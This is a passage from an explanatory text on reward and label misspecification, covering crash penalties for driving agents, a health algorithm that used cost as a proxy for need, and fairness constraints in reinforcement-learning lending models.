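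The estimate for drunk teenagers is crude. Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes for the age group and multiplied it by 37, a risk factor from a separate study of drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08. That factor may not suit teenagers, and police don't hear about every minor collision. Still, an error of a factor of ten would not close a gap of 2,000. A better objection is that one of the nine rewards should not count, because Jaritz and colleagues presented their task as a racing game, where nobody gets hurt. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

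### Why designers keep the penalty low

A harsh penalty can prevent an agent from learning to drive. Suppose the agent crashes on one trip in five early in training. With the small penalty in the 10 km example, it averages 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 points per trip, so it keeps driving and improving. With the large penalty, it averages 80 − 2,000 = −1,920 points, so it correctly learns to stay parked and gathers no more driving experience.

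Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the task with the way of teaching it. How bad a crash is should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. A designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or can set the true penalty but train with a smaller one at first, raising it to full strength as the agent improves. An agent that crashes on one trip in 200 would average 99.5 − 50 = 49.5 points under the large penalty, so it would have no reason to stop driving. Because the smaller penalty is temporary, the best policy at the end of training is also best under the true reward. Knox and colleagues only propose this, and leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from a reward that passes the checks.

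Collision penalties vary widely in recent papers. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a penalty "like -3000", but its effect depends on how much the agent can earn by driving. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for each collision, and keeps driving after a collision. A car that collides once and still reaches its goal therefore earns 0.25, more than a car that never moves.

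*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead replaces the car's entire return for a 3.2-second stretch with −5 if the car collides or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area at any point in that stretch. Progress earlier in the stretch can't offset the penalty, but rewards from previous stretches remain.

A low penalty can also be deliberate. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) give agents 0.25 points per waypoint and multiply the collision penalty by a random number between 0 and 1, aiming to fill the simulator with diverse drivers. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision ranges across agents from almost nothing to nearly the reward for eight waypoints.

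### Tuning the reward by trial and error

All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked in much the same way. They wrote a reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until satisfied. This may be why the driving papers contain no loophole as blatant as the one that let the boat earn reward by circling in a lagoon, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles and fix the reward.

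The reward defines the task, so a designer who adjusts it by trial and error is changing the task to suit one agent. The resulting reward may work only with that learning algorithm and length of training, which would make any comparison with another algorithm unfair. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: when designers tune a separate shaping reward, and when they learn from an agent's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

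Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested these worries in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Their experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

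Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such reward functions and found that ones that worked well with one discount factor, learning rate or algorithm often worked badly with another. In many of the experiments, the functions' rankings under different settings were largely uncorrelated.

They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could. Sixty-eight percent overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53 percent wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. The experts tended to judge each situation by itself, whereas an agent maximises its total reward. For example, if the reward for having quenched its thirst is too generous, the agent's best policy is to stand by the water and drink. Driving lacks two advantages of this task, which had only four numbers to set and an exact measure of success.

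*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the same pattern. The designers first rewarded the car for every second it kept moving. The car avoided collisions but became "too conservative", so they switched to a reward of 0.5 for accelerating or driving at top speed and 0 for slowing down or driving slowly. The new reward produces faster driving, but the car also earns half a point less for braking than for accelerating.

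### People the reward leaves out

A reward that omits an outcome gives it a value of zero. If the reward includes progress but not comfort, for example, the agent has no reason to avoid harsh acceleration. Knox and colleagues list many people with a stake in how a car drives, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators, and note that their interests differ between regions. None of the ten rewards they studied closely has a term for fuel or pollution. Only one, from Liang and colleagues (2018), varies the crash penalty with what the car hits, subtracting 100 points for a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for anything else.

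The choice of sensors can also leave people out. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, 2022) give the example of a self-driving car that senses only the road surface, which shifts the burden of safety from its designers to pedestrians. They propose that developers keep "Reward Reports", which record what a system optimises, whom it affects and how it changes after deployment.

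Penalizing collisions with pedestrians does not guarantee their safety. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these final rewards alone, a car that hit a pedestrian on half its trips and arrived on the other half would average 5 points, compared with 0 for never setting out. A separate limit on risk could still rule out that policy.

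The size of the crash penalty is a matter of fairness as well as safety, because the passenger gets the benefit of the trip while people outside the car bear part of the risk. The penalty determines how much risk to them the agent will accept in exchange for completing the trip. A designer who tunes it by trial and error is choosing how much danger pedestrians should accept based on what works in training.

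Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead, which would at least make the trade-offs explicit. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 and a crash kills one person, the indifference point is about one fatal crash per 1.16 million trips, or 11.6 million km. Other outcomes are harder to price. Even progress is difficult, because a car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but few passengers would consider them equally good.

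### Testing rewards against people's preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the preference test into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of drives, or pairs of gambles between drives, and the designer checks how often the reward's expected returns give the same order. If there are no ties, the score is

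(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs,

which runs from −1 to 1. Calculating it doesn't require training an agent.

In the driving example, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. This reward passes the preference test. But a policy that crashes 10 percent of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that risk disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs among these four options, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The crash return would have to fall below −90 to correct the order. Because every pair counts equally, a reward can score fairly high and still get the most important pair wrong.

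The score seems to help designers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on target 63 percent of the time when the designers had seen the score, and 20 percent when they hadn't. The groups had only six and five members, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The designers who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

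Other researchers have used the score to assess software-generated rewards, often without asking people for their preferences. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) filtered rewards for a racing game by their agreement with a vision-language model's preferences, but concluded that the filter probably helped little given the available data. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) used the score to evaluate learned rewards, with simulated human preferences in one set of experiments and a language model's judgements in another.

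Everyday practice has changed less than the tools. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' eight checks, and considered some of those impractical to do by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that speed control and distance from the lane centre remain among the most common reward terms in CARLA research. In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues still described trial and error as the usual method.

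Some researchers have automated that method. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, an agent trains on it, and the model revises it based on the results. One system first checks that a new reward ranks earlier successes above earlier failures, much like the preference test. The comparison uses simulated robots, not cars, and two of its authors rated the robots' behaviour. Nine of 67 policies for walking or crawling earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A policy for a robot that scratches a patient's itch also scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

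## A health programme that used cost to measure need

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose which patients get it. A fault in how the software ranks thousands of patients is hard to notice, because no single decision looks odd. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted what each patient would cost, and health systems treated the result as a prediction of need.

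The software was a supervised predictor, not a reinforcement learning agent, since it took no actions and received no reward. It learned from past records to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. That spending was the label, and it stood in for what the health system wanted, just as a proxy reward does.

### Same score, different illness

The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict spending in the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

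The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Identifying them is a causal problem, because it requires estimating how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, so the task becomes predicting need. The developers then used cost as a proxy for need.

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. For example, among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

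To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This widely quoted figure comes from the simulated swaps rather than a retrained model, and the swaps rely on how ill each patient turned out to be, which isn't available when patients are scored. They also go in only one direction, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off never gains a place. The figure is therefore stronger evidence of the size of the gap than of what a better score would achieve.

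### Accurate about cost for both groups

Obermeyer and colleagues found that the score was not calibrated for health but was nearly calibrated for cost, the label it predicted. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, and at the median the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Someone who checked the score only against cost would have found little sign of bias.

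The two results are compatible because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had lower costs for specialists and planned hospital surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including problems with transport, the demands of work and child care, discrimination by doctors, and patients' distrust of the health system. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

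*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* attributes the bias to Black patients typically having lower costs. In this sample, their costs were lower only when compared with those of equally ill white patients. Black patients' costs were higher overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker.

In a made-up example, patients A and B each have four chronic conditions. A lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly, so her care cost $12,000 last year. B works shifts and has no car, so she missed appointments and her care cost $8,000. If nothing changes, each patient's care will cost the same next year as it did last year, and a score based on past cost will predict both costs exactly. A cut-off of $11,000 admits A to the programme and leaves out B.

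Suppose spending is always $3,000 per condition in A's group and $2,000 in B's. A patient like A qualifies with four conditions, whereas a patient like B needs six. In general, if spending is k dollars per condition, a score of r dollars corresponds to r/k conditions. Better cost predictions cannot fix this, because even a perfect prediction of cost corresponds to more illness in whichever group has the lower k.

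### The same fault in a reward

Suppose a reinforcement learning agent makes the enrolment decision in one step, as in the tutoring example. It receives 0 for leaving a patient out. For enrolling a patient, it receives either a cost reward (the patient's annual cost minus $11,000) or a health reward (the patient's number of conditions minus three).

| Policy | Cost reward | Health reward |
|---|---|---|
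| Enrol neither | 0 | 0 |
| Enrol A only | 1,000 | 1 |
| Enrol B only | −3,000 | 1 |
| Enrol both | −2,000 | 2 |

An agent trained on the cost reward learns to enrol only A, while one trained on the health reward enrols both. If health is the true objective, the two rewards are hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because switching from both patients to A alone raises the cost reward and lowers the health reward. Yet the agent has found no loophole like the boat's lagoon. It has simply learned to select expensive patients, as its designer specified. (Insurers record costs whether or not a patient enrols, so the example avoids the selective labels that complicate lending.)

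Rewarding the agent for money saved could be worse for B. Care management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some costs, such as primary care and help at home. If the programme spared A a hospital stay, her costs would fall. B's costs might rise, because she would see the specialists she had been missing. The agent would then lose reward for enrolling her.

### Choosing a different label

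Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three predictors of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each score.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
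|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three predictors perform fairly similarly on all the outcomes, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The choice of label affects who gets help much more than it affects the usual measures of accuracy.

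The table also shows that total cost was a poor label even for a purely financial goal. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since one aim of the programmes is to reduce spending. One could argue that a health system that cares only about money got the score it wanted, so the result was unfair but correctly specified. However, such a system should care about the costs it can prevent. Predicting those costs directly identifies more of them than predicting total cost does, and selects a group with about 50% more Black patients.

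Changing the label was enough to change who was selected, even though the inputs stayed the same. *Toward equitable digital health* presents the use of cost as an example of badly chosen input features. Past costs were among the software's inputs, but the experiment shows that the label had an effect of its own.

Doctors had the final say over enrolment but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, not significantly different from the 18.3 percent expected if patients had been enrolled at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

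After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, which makes it unlikely that the original finding was peculiar to one hospital. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The new label was still an experiment in 2019, and the researchers hoped it would lead to changes in a future version of the product.

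### Testing whether cost measures need

Jacobs and Wallach use this case to show how to test construct validity. The simplest test is whether a measure looks plausible, and cost passes because sicker people generally have higher healthcare costs. Another is to list everything that affects the measure and check whether each factor should. Cost fails this test because it depends on access to care as well as on health, which a developer could have discovered before collecting any data.

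The remaining tests compare the scores with other information:

- **Other measures of the same thing.** These need to be valid themselves. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A score could do well in that comparison and still be a poor measure of need.
- **Outcomes left out of the score.** Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differed in blood pressure, blood sugar and other signs of illness.
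- **Established facts.** Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.90 active conditions and white patients 1.20. Their average scores were at the 52nd and 50th percentiles, so the scores barely reflect the difference.
- **Influence of something else.** Jacobs and Wallach point out that only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black, which they find surprising given the racial disparities in American health.
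- **Consequences.** Using the scores gave less extra help to a group that was already in worse health.

Black patients made up 18 percent of those above the automatic cut-off but only 11.9 percent of the sample. About 4.5 percent of Black patients were above the cut-off, compared with 2.8 percent of white patients. Their share was low only in relation to how ill they were. Comparing these selection rates would have suggested that the score favoured Black patients. This complicates a suggestion in the review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. The review says that a metric that doesn't depend on a model's performance might have revealed the disparity during development, and comparing selection rates is one such metric.

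### Three ways history enters the data

Black patients had received less care than equally ill white patients, so the software's label, which used cost to measure need, understated how much care they needed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which gives the arrest data behind COMPAS a similar flaw.

History can also determine who is in the sample. *Toward equitable digital health* describes a model trained mainly on patients at large urban hospitals, which may do poorly for rural patients whose symptoms and local services differ. The care management study has a similar gap. Everyone in it had insurance, so its results can't show how the score would work for uninsured people. Collecting data on missing groups can help with this problem, but more cost data would not have helped B.

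Finally, a model can learn from past human decisions as examples to follow. The usual illustration is the Amazon résumé screener that Rudner and Toner discuss. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources, gives a fuller account. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral towards the offending terms it had found, but it couldn't be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways, just as the care management software had been unfair even though it left out race.

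It is unclear how well the tool illustrates learning from past decisions. Rudner and Toner say Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired, whereas Dastin says it learned from résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men. If the models learned what a typical applicant looked like, the problem came from who had applied rather than from managers' choices. Dastin does not explain how the training data distinguished good candidates from bad ones.

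It is also unknown whether the tool affected anyone's chances of getting a job. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The project ended partly because of bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

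### What a health label still misses

Replacing cost with health helps only if the records describe health accurately. The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. Suppose doctors have diagnosed only two of B's four conditions. The health reward for enrolling her is then 2 − 3 = −1, and the agent leaves her out again.

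*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that diagnoses depend on clinicians' judgement and on local resources. Physical measurements can be biased too. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups than for others.

This weakness also affects the evidence for relabelling. The 84 percent reduction counts recorded conditions, and the new label was partly a measure of health. The test would show an improvement even if the count and the label both left out the same undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients are more likely to go undiagnosed, the original gap was larger than the study estimated, and part of it would remain after the change.

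A model's inputs can cause a similar problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are more likely to appear in the records of people who use a lot of health care. Even with a perfect label, a model that uses such predictors could underestimate the risk for patients who use little care.

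A count of conditions is also a crude summary of health. Unless the designer weights the conditions by severity, mild arthritis counts as much as heart failure. The count also doesn't measure how much a patient would gain from the programme, so the assumption that the neediest benefit most remains untested.

Later audits support changing the label but also find problems that the change does not fix. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduced AEquity, a metric based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients whom a total-cost score rated as high risk, the metric differed between Black and white patients by 0.47. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically significant. Among lower-risk patients, however, the racial differences remained significant.

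*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) audited models trained on the artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Switching from a cost label to a health label reduced the racial gap in predicted illness by about 0.47 conditions. The match with the AEquity figure is a coincidence, as the units differ. The cost-trained model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. A check for race alone would have missed this disparity, which did not appear in the health-trained model. Because the data are artificial, these figures may not hold for real patients.

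Audits of real patients need reliable data on health outcomes, which are expensive to collect because experts often have to review the records. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that an audit based only on a small set of reviewed records gives imprecise estimates and can miss disparities. It proposes combining the reviewed records with the much larger number of unreviewed ones. Cost data, by contrast, are already in every insurance claim, which is partly why cost was a convenient label.

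## Lending decisions whose effects on groups build up over time

A loan changes the borrower's credit record, which lenders rely on for their next decision. A rule that treats two groups equally now can therefore leave one of them with lower credit scores later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens.

### When a loan lowers a score

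In their model, each person has a credit score that determines the probability ρ of repaying a loan. Repaying raises the score and defaulting lowers it, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues set the gain at 75 points and the loss at 150 in their experiment, so the expected change from a loan is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

This is zero when ρ is two thirds. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average.

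The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, its expected profit is proportional to ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4, which is zero at ρ = 80%. If a default costs ten times as much, the bank breaks even at about 91%. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is above the borrower's, because a bank risks the whole loan to earn only the interest. Under this assumption, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, but it refuses some people whom a loan would help.

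A fairness rule can lead a bank to lend past the borrowers' break-even point. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from a bank that earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default.

| Chance of repaying | Large group (900) | Small group (100) | Expected profit per loan | Expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 720 | 20 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 90 | 20 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 40% | 90 | 60 | −2 | −60 |

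Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to the top row, which contains 80% of the large group and 20% of the small one. Suppose a regulator requires equal approval rates. The bank would lose 540 profitable loans if it cut the large group's rate to 20%, so it does better by raising the small group's rate to 80%, even though it then has to lend to 40 people who will probably default.

| Lending rule | Loans to small group | Small group's average score change | Bank's total profit |
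|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20 | +10.5 | 370 |
| Equal approval rates | 80 | −12 | 280 |
| Equal true positive rates | about 81 | −12.9 | 277 |
| Highest average score for small group | 40 | +12 | 360 |

Equal approval is a proxy for the small group's welfare, and here the bank satisfies it in a way that makes the group worse off. Equal true positive rates do no better in this example. Liu and colleagues show that either rule can help where the other harms, and that equal true positive rates can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit.

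In the last row, the bank follows an alternative they suggest and maximises the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. This costs the bank only 10 units, but it requires a reliable prediction of how loans change scores.

The equal-approval rule helps the small group if the groups are closer in size. With 750 people in the large group and 250 in the small one, and the same proportions in each row, the bank's best common rate is 40%. The small group's average rises by 12 points instead of 10.5. The bank reaches the common rate partly by halving its approvals in the large group, and its profit falls from 325 to 150.

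Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as 82%. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Requiring equal true positive rates had about the same effect as maximising profit, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it. A more cautious bank refuses more people whom a loan would help, so a fairness rule can help more of them.

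Fairness rules also look better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. The bank then lends that group too little to begin with, so a rule that increases lending is less likely to raise it too far.

### A hundred steps instead of one

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) extended the lending model to many steps. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) summarises the results for Google, which released the simulation software. One simulated bank maximised profit, and another maximised profit while keeping true positive rates equal at each step.

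Over 100 steps, the second bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. The group's scores fell, and the credit gap grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. This is consistent with the warning drawn from the one-step model, although equalising true positive rates did not cause such harm in Liu and colleagues' own experiment.

Running the simulation for longer changed two conclusions. The disadvantaged group also received many more loans from the second bank, so whether it was worse off depends on whether one counts credit scores or access to credit. Equal true positive rates at every step also did not produce equal rates over the whole run. For example, suppose that in year one a bank approves 40% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in year two it approves 80%. If one group has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, its overall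 rate is (40 + 240)/400, or 70%. If the other has 300 and then 100, its overall rate is (120 + 80)/400, or 50%, and a regulator who checked each year separately would miss the gap.

### Lending as a sequential decision problem

A reinforcement learning agent can take later steps into account when it decides on a loan. The state holds the applicants' scores, groups and credit histories. The action is to approve or refuse each applicant, and the reward is the bank's profit. Repayments and defaults change the scores in the next state.

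Looking ahead can make a bank more generous. Suppose an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying, so that a loan loses the bank 0.25 units on average. If he repays, his chance of repaying a second loan rises to 90%, and that loan is worth 0.5 units. If he defaults, the bank refuses him next time. With a discount factor of 0.9, lending to him is worth

−0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.09,

so the agent approves the loan. With a discount factor of 0.6, it is worth −0.025 and the agent refuses. In both cases the agent cares about his score only as a source of profit.

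In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari and colleagues (2017) proposed a fairness requirement based on merit. In state s, an agent may choose action a with higher probability than a′ only if Q(s, a) > Q(s, a′), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. If each action gives the same loan to a different applicant, the agent may never favour an applicant with a lower long-run value.

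The best policy already satisfies this requirement, but the requirement makes that policy very slow to learn. An agent that doesn't yet know which action is better has to choose between them with equal probability. Suppose the reward lies at the end of a chain of 20 states, where one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. Choosing at random, the agent takes about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the end. Jabbari and colleagues proved that the learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the rule instead forbids favouring an action only when it is worse by more than a set margin, the learning time grows polynomially.

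This kind of fairness also doesn't restrict how an agent treats groups. If Q measures the bank's profit, an agent could refuse nearly everyone in a poor group and still meet the definition.

Satija and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, compare groups directly. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns for two groups under policy π, they require

|J₁(π) − J₂(π)| ≤ ε.

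They also give an algorithm for small problems that, with high probability, never breaks this limit, even while learning. The difficulty is choosing the return. A bank that earned equal profits from two groups could meet the limit while one group fell into debt, so the return has to measure something borrowers care about.

### Enforcing a limit on the gap

A designer can enforce such a limit with a penalty. The agent maximises

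profit − λ(gap − ε),

where the weight λ is never negative. Training raises λ while the gap exceeds ε and lowers it otherwise. Suppose one policy earns 100 with a gap of 30, another earns 90 with a gap of 5, and ε is 5. At λ = 0.2, the first policy scores 95 and the second 90, so the agent prefers the first. That policy breaks the limit, so λ rises, and once it passes 0.4 the agent switches to the second.

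In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) trained lending agents with adjustable penalties of this kind. They simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using a public income dataset in which the men start out wealthier. People apply more often when their group is wealthier and when the bank has recently approved others in it. The table shows averages over ten runs for three agents that learn how their own lending affects who applies.

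| Penalty | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Gap in average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

Penalising the gap in true positive rates achieved very little, because the agent soon made the rates nearly equal and the weight λ fell to its minimum. After that, the agent was in effect maximising profit. Men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The penalty on the wealth gap, by contrast, stayed active because that gap kept reopening. With the same wealth penalty, an agent that ignored its effect on applications did worse, ending with a gap of 745 and a profit of 0.37 million.

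In the simulator used by Palit and colleagues, a default costs the bank money but never reduces the borrower's wealth, so lending too much to a group can't make it poorer. The simulation therefore doesn't test the harm that Liu and colleagues described, although Palit and colleagues claim to refute the delayed impact of fairness by penalising the wealth gap. Their result is better evidence for the narrower point that equal treatment of applicants may do little for a group that applies less.

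A policy that becomes fair in the long run may be unfair at first. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), a simulated lender's approval and repayment rates eventually became similar across groups, but they differed widely during the first 20 steps, and applicants refused in that period might reasonably object.

### What a refusal hides

To calculate a true positive rate, a lender has to know which applicants would have repaid, but it sees repayment only from the people it approves. Palit and colleagues build this problem, called selective labels, into their simulator. If a lender wrongly believes that applicants from some neighbourhood will default, it refuses them all and never sees a repayment that would prove it wrong.

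The missing labels can also make an unfair lender look fair. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants who would repay, and the lender approves 80 of them in one group and 40 in the other. The true positive rates are 80% and 40%. But the lender observes repayment only for applicants it approved, so the rates calculated from its data are 100% for both groups, however unequally it refused applicants who would have repaid.

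People may also drop out of the data. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates applicants who stop applying after unjust refusals. Without a fairness rule, the lender's record appeared to improve because disadvantaged applicants had stopped applying.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, propose to fill in the missing labels with a predictive model and to limit the damage from its mistakes. For a gap in repayment ability between groups 1 and 0, they show that

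observed gap = true gap + r₁e₁ − r₀e₀,

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e is the model's average error for those people. Suppose group 1 is 12 percentage points more likely to repay. If the lender refuses 60% of group 0 and overestimates the refused applicants' chance of repaying by 20 points, then r₀e₀ = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With no error for group 1, the observed gap is zero.

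The lender can't measure e directly, so it estimates it from approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. Suppose its only policy so far has approved 20% of one type of applicant and 80% of another. Refused applicants are mostly of the first type, so each approved applicant of that type counts 16 times as much as one of the second. Weighting can't help with a type of applicant the lender has never approved.

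Valdrighi and colleagues' method, SELLF, therefore adds two penalties to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. One applies when the observed gap exceeds half the permitted gap, which leaves the other half as a margin for the model's errors. The other grows with the squared weights, which encourages the agent to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

The test used a simulated lender with credit scores from 1 to 10. A score rises by one after a repayment and falls by one after a default, and the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. The permitted gap in true positive rates was 0.05.

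| Agent | True gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three constrained methods using approved applicants' labels | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method given everyone's true label | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The three constrained methods behaved much like the profit-only agent because the gap they could observe was always zero. SELLF met the limit without seeing the hidden labels. (The paper's text gives its gap as 0.05, not 0.03.)

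SELLF probably reduces profit by a larger percentage than the table suggests. Each agent starts with 1,000 units, and the reward figures seem to include them. If so, SELLF earned about 246 units, roughly 60% less than the 625 earned by the profit-only agent.

The results in other settings were weaker. In a simulation of bail decisions based on COMPAS data, SELLF reduced the gap in accuracy from 0.09 to 0.05. In a simulation based on a Brazilian school exam, it reduced the gap in pass rates only from 0.15 to 0.12. The method with access to the true labels also reached 0.12, and no method reduced the gap to 0.05.

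The guarantee behind SELLF requires every type of refused applicant to have had some chance of approval. A lender might accept this for small loans to gain information, but releasing or jailing defendants partly at random is harder to defend. Valdrighi and colleagues also tested a version that refuses anyone whose approval probability is below 25%, which violates this requirement. That version still met the limit in the lending and bail simulations, although the guarantee no longer applies.

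### Patrols that create their own crime data

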